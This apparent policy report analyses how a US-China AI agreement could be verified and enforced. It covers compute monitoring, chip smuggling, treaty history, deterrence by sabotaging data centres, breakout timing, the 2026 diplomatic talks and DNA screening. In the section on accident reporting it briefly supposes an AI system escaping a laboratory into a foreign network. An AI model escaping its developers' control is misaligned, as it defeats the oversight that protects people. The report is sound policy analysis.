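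Equipment that both governments helped to design would be easier to accept than a feature an American company added under American law. Inspectors could bring two identical devices, and the host could choose one at random to install and take the other apart. Arms controllers have long considered this method for nuclear instruments. The method is harder to use with advanced chips, because a hidden change might be too small to find without special equipment, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to compare a finished chip with its published design.

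Baker and colleagues also warn against using the same device both to monitor and to punish. If a tap could switch off a data centre, anyone who gained control of the tap could switch off the data centre. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### What compute checks can't reach

Checks on compute are least effective for models whose weights are already public, because running or retraining a model takes far fewer chips than the original training did. An agreement could require developers to keep future weights inside monitored data centres, where inspectors could watch how people used them. Scher and Thiergart consider strong security of this kind a promising way to monitor models in use, though it would have to stop both thieves and developers from taking the weights out. It would also end the open release of the most capable models, which would hurt Chinese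 companies more than American ones.

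## What happens when a state cheats

Inspectors can report a violation, but neither they nor a court can make a great power stop. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

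The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has the same weakness, because complaints under it go to the Security Council, whose five permanent members hold vetoes. When Russia asked the Council in 2022 to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Even if Russia had won enough votes, an American veto would have blocked the investigation.

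An agreement between great powers has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because of how the other would respond to cheating. The response has to come soon enough to matter, and a state tempted to cheat has to believe beforehand that it will come.

### What an injured state can do

According to Egel and Vaynman, when one state cheats, the other usually stops complying too, sometimes secretly but more often by formally withdrawing. How quickly the other state can respond depends on what it has kept ready. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it needed nearly eight months to prepare a series of atmospheric tests.

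A state also cannot convincingly threaten to resume an activity it gave up as useless. The United States, for example, had little reason to answer the Soviet biological weapons programme with one of its own.

Sanctions leave the agreement in place, but governments have to agree to impose them, and sanctions often take years to work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto held by permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. If a participant alleged a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. A permanent member is unlikely to accept such a rule for sanctions against itself. China can also retaliate,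 as it did in April 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals.

Export controls on chips affect AI more directly. But the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022, and it can't threaten a penalty that it already imposes. It would first have to relax the controls, as it did in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Washington could stop such sales if China cheated, but chips already delivered would go on working.

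Finally, a state could try to disable its rival's AI project by sabotage or attack.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the state responding | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume the banned activity | Weeks if people and equipment are ready, years if not | Loses the benefits of the agreement | High if the state wants the activity, low if it doesn't |
| Sanctions | Weeks or months to impose, often years to work | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Low against a large trading partner |
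| Chip export controls | Immediate for new sales, slow to affect existing data centres | Lost sales | High, but only while there are sales to stop |
| Disabling an AI project | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Retaliation, possibly war | Moderate for cyberattacks, low for missile strikes |

### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks and military aircraft. From the mid-1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler announced that he had an air force and was introducing conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of its own, well above the Versailles limit. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, and nobody stopped them.

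Dodge and Hochberg blame a lack of political will, and the reasons for it go back to 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, after Germany fell behind on reparations. German workers refused to cooperate, Britain disapproved, and the troops left in 1925 having gained little for the expense. In 1936 French commanders overestimated the German army and did not want to act without Britain, where many people now thought the treaty was unfair.

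Dodge and Hochberg treat this as an argument against arms control. But Britain and France knew about the violations, and they would have had to decide whether to confront Germany even without a treaty. The case is stronger evidence against relying on a treaty that one side never wanted and the others no longer think worth enforcing.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the INF missile

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited interceptors. It also allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

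The United States stayed in the treaty. It raised the matter in the commission the two countries had set up for such disputes, declared the radar a violation, and later made its removal a condition for a new treaty on long-range weapons. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. Egel and Vaynman point out that the two countries had meanwhile negotiated the INF Treaty.

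The American response took six years to succeed. The United States could safely wait because the radar was unfinished, and one radar could not defend a country. Soviet documents suggest that officials had chosen the site largely because building further north would have cost more. Gorbachev also wanted further agreements, which the United States could withhold.

In 2013 American officials told Moscow that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, appeared to break the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and in 2014 they said so publicly. Russia replied that the missile was legal because its range was under 500 kilometres. Russia kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

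Threatening to end the INF Treaty was unlikely to work. Putin had complained since at least 2007 that it denied Russia weapons that its neighbours could build, and some American officials wanted such missiles to counter China's. Neither government expected to lose much if the treaty ended, so even certain detection would have been a weak deterrent.

A state that leaves a treaty also loses the information the treaty provides. Egel and Vaynman note that flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States address Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, despite US complaints about Russian compliance. The United States could share what the flights revealed without exposing its spies or satellites.

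### How well the chip controls hold

Smuggling has weakened the American controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but its range started at 10,000.

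Trade records suggest that restricted chips reach China through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS, which investigates illicit trade, also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had probably acquired restricted chips directly (C4ADS, 2026).

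In December 2026 American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had sent servers with Nvidia chips to China and then shown American inspectors replicas, according to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). One of the accused, a Chinese executive, owns a company that makes parts for missiles and radars, according to the Justice Department. The same trick could fool inspectors who verify an AI agreement by counting chips. They can't detect replicas just by looking at the racks, but they can by making each machine perform a calculation.

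Chinese customers have also been able to rent chips abroad without breaking the rules. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no cap on how much a customer could rent, and cloud companies do not publish how much customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power, including rented chips, as equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The restrictions Washington announced in November 2026 were partly meant to close this gap in the rules.

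Controls on the means of making chips have held much better. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Finished chips fit in a crate, but the machines that make the most advanced ones are enormous and come from very few suppliers.

This shows how little the United States knows about where the chips are. An AI agreement would need a starting inventory, and the American controls give Chinese owners a reason to keep their chips out of it. The evidence does not show that China would break an agreement, because Beijing never promised to obey those controls.

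### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because it would put everyone else's survival at risk whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. They would begin with covert interference in training and, if necessary, go on to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance of the Cold War.

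Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act before its rival builds superintelligence. In Tan's model, whoever builds AGI first and keeps control of it dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot strike back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat less dangerous by explaining in advance how they would escalate, putting data centres far from cities, and letting each other see what those data centres are doing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the ability to disable a project could help enforce an agreement, because wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce.

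Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, apparently the first deliberate air attack on such sites in a war. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes took all three offline and disrupted banking and payments across the region. An attacker may need to hit only the cooling equipment, which is usually outside. But Iran was already at war, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

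Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with no obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the trigger, and argue that a vague threat can also deter. No rival has shut down the American power grid, for instance, though nobody knows exactly what response that would bring. The comparison is weak because everybody would notice a blackout, whereas a company could automate the last part of its research without outsiders noticing.

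A government could also misread what it saw. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials mistake a stockpile of chips for a secret project when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Officials might also miss a real breakthrough, since better methods may not require more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can stop it.

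States could reduce both abilities by putting data centres underground or spreading a training run over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing, but think one might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

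The threat of attack may also fail to deter a determined state, because the state would lose its AI project anyway if it gave the project up voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might steer it towards safer methods.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and lowering each of the three by ten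 points gives 15 percent, while raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreed limit. Breaching the limit would provide the trigger that is otherwise missing, and inspectors would make mistakes less likely. Sabotage could still lead to escalation, and a government might prefer to tolerate a violation.

### Whether the response can come in time

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining a decisive capability before others can respond. To prevent it, the injured state needs:

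*time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time the cheater needs*

All of these run from the moment the cheating begins. In the following illustration, every figure is in months, and most are assumptions.

| | Missile force | Pathogen programme | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12 | 192 | 3 |
| Decide | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Respond | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **36** | **216** | **6** |
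| **Time the cheater needs** | **72** | **24** | **About 2 to 25** |

In the missile example, a state needs 600 extra missiles to gain a decisive advantage and can build 100 a year. Satellites spot the build-up after a year, and the other side responds by putting stored warheads on missiles it already has, finishing with three years to spare. Governments have a fair idea of how fast missiles can be built, but nobody knows whether 600 extra missiles, or any number, would be decisive.

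For the pathogen programme, the detection time is the 16 years between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. The response, making and distributing vaccines, comes far too late if a weapon takes 24 months to produce, though that figure is only an assumption. The weapon may never give a decisive advantage against a country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet one did not. The largest unknown is whether a new pathogen, with a vaccine for the attacker's own people, could change that.

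The AI example assumes that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train. A hidden cluster of 660,000 H100s (Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of smuggled chips) could train it in about six weeks at the speed used earlier. The cheater then needs between two weeks and two years to turn the model into a decisive advantage. Inspectors find the violation at a quarterly check, and the other side responds with a cyberattack. The cyberattack works only if the model takes more than about four and a half months to become decisive.

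That number is unknown. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while most projections range from months to years. Nor does anyone know how much training a decisive system would take, or whether training is the right thing to measure. The outcome also depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. With a tenth as many, the run alone would take more than 14 months, and the response would come in time even on the fastest assumption.

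Governments could save time by deciding their response in advance, but an automatic response is dangerous if inspectors make mistakes. In the earlier example of re-running AI work, even a data centre that followed the rules occasionally set off a false alarm, and a government should not launch an attack in response to one.

States could also give themselves more time by making a rival's lead less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States strengthen its computer networks, infrastructure and emergency services. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it. A country can start building resilience without its rival's consent, though this may not protect anyone against the most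 extreme kinds of superintelligence.

Other countries could break out as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. The two powers would have to win over or restrain every other capable country within that time.

### Whether governments can bind themselves

A government may sincerely promise restraint and still fail to deliver it. Dodge and Hochberg expect courts to make American companies comply. But the smuggling case of December 2026 also involves employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and one of them is an American citizen awaiting trial. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe Chinese customers using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI had nominally barred them.

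Government agencies can disobey too. Five years after Nixon renounced toxin weapons, a Senate committee learned that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, because one of its scientists had decided to keep it.

Future governments are even harder to control. The Senate must approve an American treaty by a two-thirds majority, but recent presidents withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties without its consent. The United States also left the Iran deal in 2018, when international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Chinese promises have not always lasted either. In 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, and by 2018 it had reportedly put missiles there.

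Such a record makes cheating more attractive, because a state has less to lose from an agreement that may soon end. In the basic example of the detection formula, an 11 percent chance of detection per period was enough to deter cheating. If there is also a 10 percent chance per period that the other side's government will withdraw, the required chance of detection rises to 23 percent.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for a government to make its promises about powerful AI more believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Delaney considers a stronger version in which the systems would also block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would bind itself so strictly. A rival would also have to confirm that the systems followed the rule and that nobody had kept a copy without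 it.

Physical steps are harder for a new leader to reverse than treaty commitments. A new president could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice, but could not rebuild the destroyed missiles in that time. A country that had broken up its largest computing clusters would also need time to reassemble them, and its rivals might see it doing so.

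## Agreements that need little checking

An agreement doesn't need inspectors if nobody gains by breaking it. In the detection formula, T − R is what a state gains by cheating for one period. When that gain is zero or less, the required chance of detection is zero.

Some measures meet this condition because each state would take them alone, such as preventing computers from launching its nuclear missiles. Others are useful only if the rival takes part, but once it does, neither side has a reason to stop. The 1963 hotline and most of the Incidents at Sea rules are examples. What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far also roughly meets the condition. The obvious worry is that states keep such promises because the promises change very little, a concern Downs and his co-authors raised about treaties in general.

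A country does not always benefit from reporting its own accidents. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory into a Chinese network. Reporting it would do the United States 2 points of harm through embarrassment and revealed secrets. Staying silent would do 20 points of harm if China discovered the system and took it for an attack. Washington is then better off reporting only if it thinks the chance of that happening is above 10 percent. Countries would therefore mostly report accidents that were likely to be discovered anyway. Those accidents are also the most likely to start a crisis, so a reporting channel would still be worth having, but a lack of reports would not show that there had been no accidents.

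### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks drifted into politics and trade because the US sent technical experts while China sent political officials. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second meeting under Biden.

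At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both said that a person, and not an AI system, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though they signed no agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments had negotiated only when and where to announce the policy, because each already wanted it for its own reasons.

The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions is a good example of a promise that governments will mostly keep out of self-interest, since a government that let a machine decide would risk its own destruction if the machine failed. Still, a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders after such a strike, though a few officers in a bunker reportedly still had to act. The pledge also doesn't cover AI that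 detects attacks or advises the president. If a computer reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, an official with five minutes to decide may have little real control over the decision.

### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments then went two years without official AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about its Mythos model was the turning point, because it showed how quickly AI could find flaws in everybody's software.

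Trump visited Xi in Beijing the following month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef, among other things, but not AI. The evidence for an AI agreement came from officials' statements. Bessent announced that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On May 19 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is much less specific than the protocol Bessent described.

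Even the phrase that both governments wrote down, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", meant different things to them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi took it to include keeping competition within "proper limits". On that reading, new American chip restrictions could look like a breach, though Washington would be unlikely to agree.

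By July officials were planning AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to begin with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

### Washington, September 2026

China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent had met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

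Trump's public statements suggested otherwise. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, quotes a post from the same day in which Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

At the end of Xi's visit, both governments published closely matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. This is the firmest written commitment on AI the two governments have made to each other.

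The American and Chinese texts differ in two small ways. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November". The American text also uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, which is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". Both terms presumably refer to the same technology. But neither text distinguishes a serious accident from a chatbot giving bad advice, and a channel for "SI incidents" needs that distinction.

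The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Agreeing to sign a memorandum is a weaker commitment than signing it, and even a signed memorandum would not guarantee that either side answers when the other calls. In August 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

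Both incidents suggest that Beijing sees communication partly as a favour it can withdraw. If it treats the AI channel the same way, the channel will fail when relations are worst, which is when an accident would be most dangerous. A technical line between computer security agencies might be more reliable than one between ministers, because answering it would carry less political meaning.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

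On November 10 Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

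Trump and Xi met on November 19. Their reported agreements on AI rest on quite different evidence:

- Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published an account of the meeting, edited by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In it Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".
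- The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account, and no list of such guardrails is public.
- The agreement on human involvement in military decisions rests on Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. Xinhua's account doesn't mention it.

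Bessent may have been right despite Xinhua's silence, since official summaries leave out a great deal. But he described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. A warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might violate the first version but clearly doesn't violate the second. It's also unclear whether a person who merely approves a long list of targets drawn up by a computer is "involved" enough.

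This promise would be much harder to keep than the one about nuclear weapons. Each side would be tempted to let drones choose their own targets, because speed wins battles in a conventional war and a drone that loses its radio link to jamming can't carry on otherwise. Outside observers couldn't tell whether a person or a program had given the order. An unverified rule of this kind probably wouldn't last long between armies that are already fighting, though it might discourage governments from automating the decision to start a war.

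It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. As of early December there was no public report of a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, since the September session became public only when a commerce ministry spokesman mentioned it at a press conference. The two governments may also count the discussion in Shenzhen as the promised dialogue. The channel's operating rules are also unclear.

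### What the talks should be for

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would tell each other about emerging threats and ways to test for them. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan is willing to help a rival when the balance between safety and capability is right, for example with a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

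Sheehan thinks the talks would also reduce the pressure to race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety work will assume there isn't any. He doesn't expect Americans to believe Chinese promises, but he thinks experts can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems right about the experts who take part, but it is less reassuring about their country's companies, which have most of the knowledge and make most of the decisions.

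MacCarthy and Schonander take up Sheehan's idea and add rules for the talks. They want regular meetings of technical experts from government agencies, with enough senior officials to match China's delegation. The agenda would be a short list of technical problems, such as hacking, help with weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The talks would leave out red lines for now, along with Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights.

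That last exclusion avoids a dispute, but it removes one of the largest shared dangers from the agenda. They would allow joint work on making open models more secure, which they admit is an unsolved problem. Open models also have defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off OpenAI's agents in July, so his staff used an open Chinese model.

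In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that China and the United States should work together more, starting with misuse of AI by non-state actors. The governments could list kinds of infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks should never target, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable hacking, and cooperate against terrorists and AI-enabled fraud. A joint technical group would compare ways of testing models and reporting accidents.

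She suggests that the relevant agencies first name contact points for emergencies and build a fuller crisis system later. This is a sensible first step because it requires a few names and telephone numbers instead of a new institution. She also admits that Beijing has not published an agenda, so most of the proposals come from Americans.

A voluntary list of forbidden hacking targets is less self-enforcing than the rest of her plan. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall for a time, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. Intelligence services want access to a rival's power grid in case of war, and an AI agreement wouldn't change that.

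McGuire would go furthest, bargaining for limits on China's AI in return for "modest constraints" on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the dialogue like arms control. It does, but that is a weak objection if the danger requires limits.

The disagreement is mainly about where the danger comes from. If most of it comes from carelessness that each country can correct at home, Sheehan's approach deals with most of it. But if it comes from the race itself, the two countries could exchange excellent safety advice and still race into a disaster. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. McGuire's plan tries to solve the harder problem of the race, but it would need the inspections and threats that the modest designs avoid.

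The designs can be combined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. But such steps don't automatically lead to limits, since governments can exchange testing methods for ten years without agreeing to stop work if a test gives a particular result.

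### Trading safety for chips

All the American proposals would keep chip controls out of the safety talks. Sheehan says that if Chinese officials will improve safety only in return for looser controls, the United States should walk away, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington, in turn, shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

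Beijing has good reason to want the trade. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. That week Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation China launched in July, warned at the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Xiao suggests only that governments avoid new sanctions or restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

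The case for a trade is stronger than its American critics acknowledge. In the worked example where a disaster harmed one state more than the other, a concession on a separate issue could persuade the less vulnerable state to hold back. Chips are an obvious concession, since China wants them and the United States controls the supply. Washington might also be able to withhold later shipments if China broke its word.

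But a reward makes sense only if the other side wouldn't act without it and the action can be verified. Rewarding China for testing its own models for dangerous abilities would give it a reason to stop testing until the reward arrived, and American officials would have trouble telling a thorough test from a token one. Rewarding it for keeping the weights of its most capable models private would make more sense, because Chinese companies would lose customers by complying and anyone could see if they broke the restriction. However, China could resume publishing weights at any time after receiving the chips, which the United States could not take back.

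Offering chips may not get Washington much in return at the moment, either. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that there was a "paucity of orders" for it because China was building up its own industry. Beijing may simply want chips better than the H200, but those are the ones Washington is least willing to sell.

Keeping the subjects apart will be difficult. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue inside the trade negotiations, and Bessent, who leads for the United States, is also negotiating tariffs. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the summit. Officials who are also negotiating tariffs will still have that dispute in mind when they discuss AI.

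### Screening DNA orders

In biology, DNA synthesis screening comes closest to an incident channel in cost and usefulness. To screen an order, a company compares it with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Two rival governments can fairly safely agree to make commercial DNA suppliers screen their orders. A state with a secret weapons programme can make its own DNA, so it gains nothing by leaving suppliers unscreened. Even if it exempted its own laboratories, screening could still serve its purpose, which is to stop amateurs, criminals and small groups. The companies are the ones tempted to skimp on checks, because checks cost money, delay orders and annoy customers.

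One lax supplier weakens everybody's screening. Suppose 90 percent of suppliers screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all. A buyer who tries five at random has a 41 percent chance of finding a lax one, and a buyer who knows which ones are lax can go straight to them. Refusing an order without reporting it mostly sends the customer elsewhere. But if every supplier that refused a suspicious order also reported it, the buyer's first random attempt would have a 90 percent chance of alerting the authorities.

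Real screening falls far short of 90 percent. Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Turning fragments into a working virus takes considerable skill, but screening is meant to stop people before they get the fragments. AI tools can also redesign toxins so that screening software often misses them, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

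American rules on screening have been unsettled. The government has published voluntary screening guidance since 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to replace those rules within 90 days and improve enforcement, but the office missed the deadline. As of early 2026 no federal law required companies to screen orders from private customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require it.

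China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and biological materials to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. It doesn't specifically require DNA suppliers to screen the sequences they make. Some large companies with Chinese operations, including GenScript and BGI, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a malicious buyer would look for a supplier among the remaining 20 percent.

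Both countries also have to deal with benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Unless the machine itself checks the sequence, its owner can bypass the suppliers. Buyers can also split an order between companies so that none of them sees the whole. Suppliers can catch this only by comparing orders, which are often trade secrets. Researchers at MIT, Tsinghua and elsewhere have built a free system, SecureDNA, that encrypts both the customer's sequence and the list of dangerous ones while it compares them. It shows that Americans and Chinese can build this kind of tool together, but not that suppliers in both countries can be persuaded to use it.

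An agreement could be short. Each government would require every supplier and machine maker on its territory to screen, and would forbid its own laboratories to buy from anyone who didn't. The ban on buying would put pressure on suppliers in third countries that want American or Chinese customers. Checking would be unusually easy because inspectors could place disguised orders, as the MIT team did, and see what arrived, without entering a building. The two governments would first have to agree on harmless test sequences so that nobody mistook a test for a real threat.

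### The Tianjin guidelines

The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* apply to scientists rather than suppliers. At BWC meetings in 2015, China proposed a code of conduct for biologists, and Pakistan later joined the proposal. Tianjin University then worked on a new version with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in Baltimore, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. They finished it in July 2021, during the pandemic, when the Chinese and US governments could barely discuss biology without accusing each other of wrongdoing.

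The guidelines have ten short principles. They ask scientists to consider how others could misuse their work, weigh the risks before starting an experiment, and be careful about what they publish. They also ask universities and companies to train their staff and make somebody responsible for oversight. The principles are voluntary and leave each institution to write its own rules and decide on any penalties.

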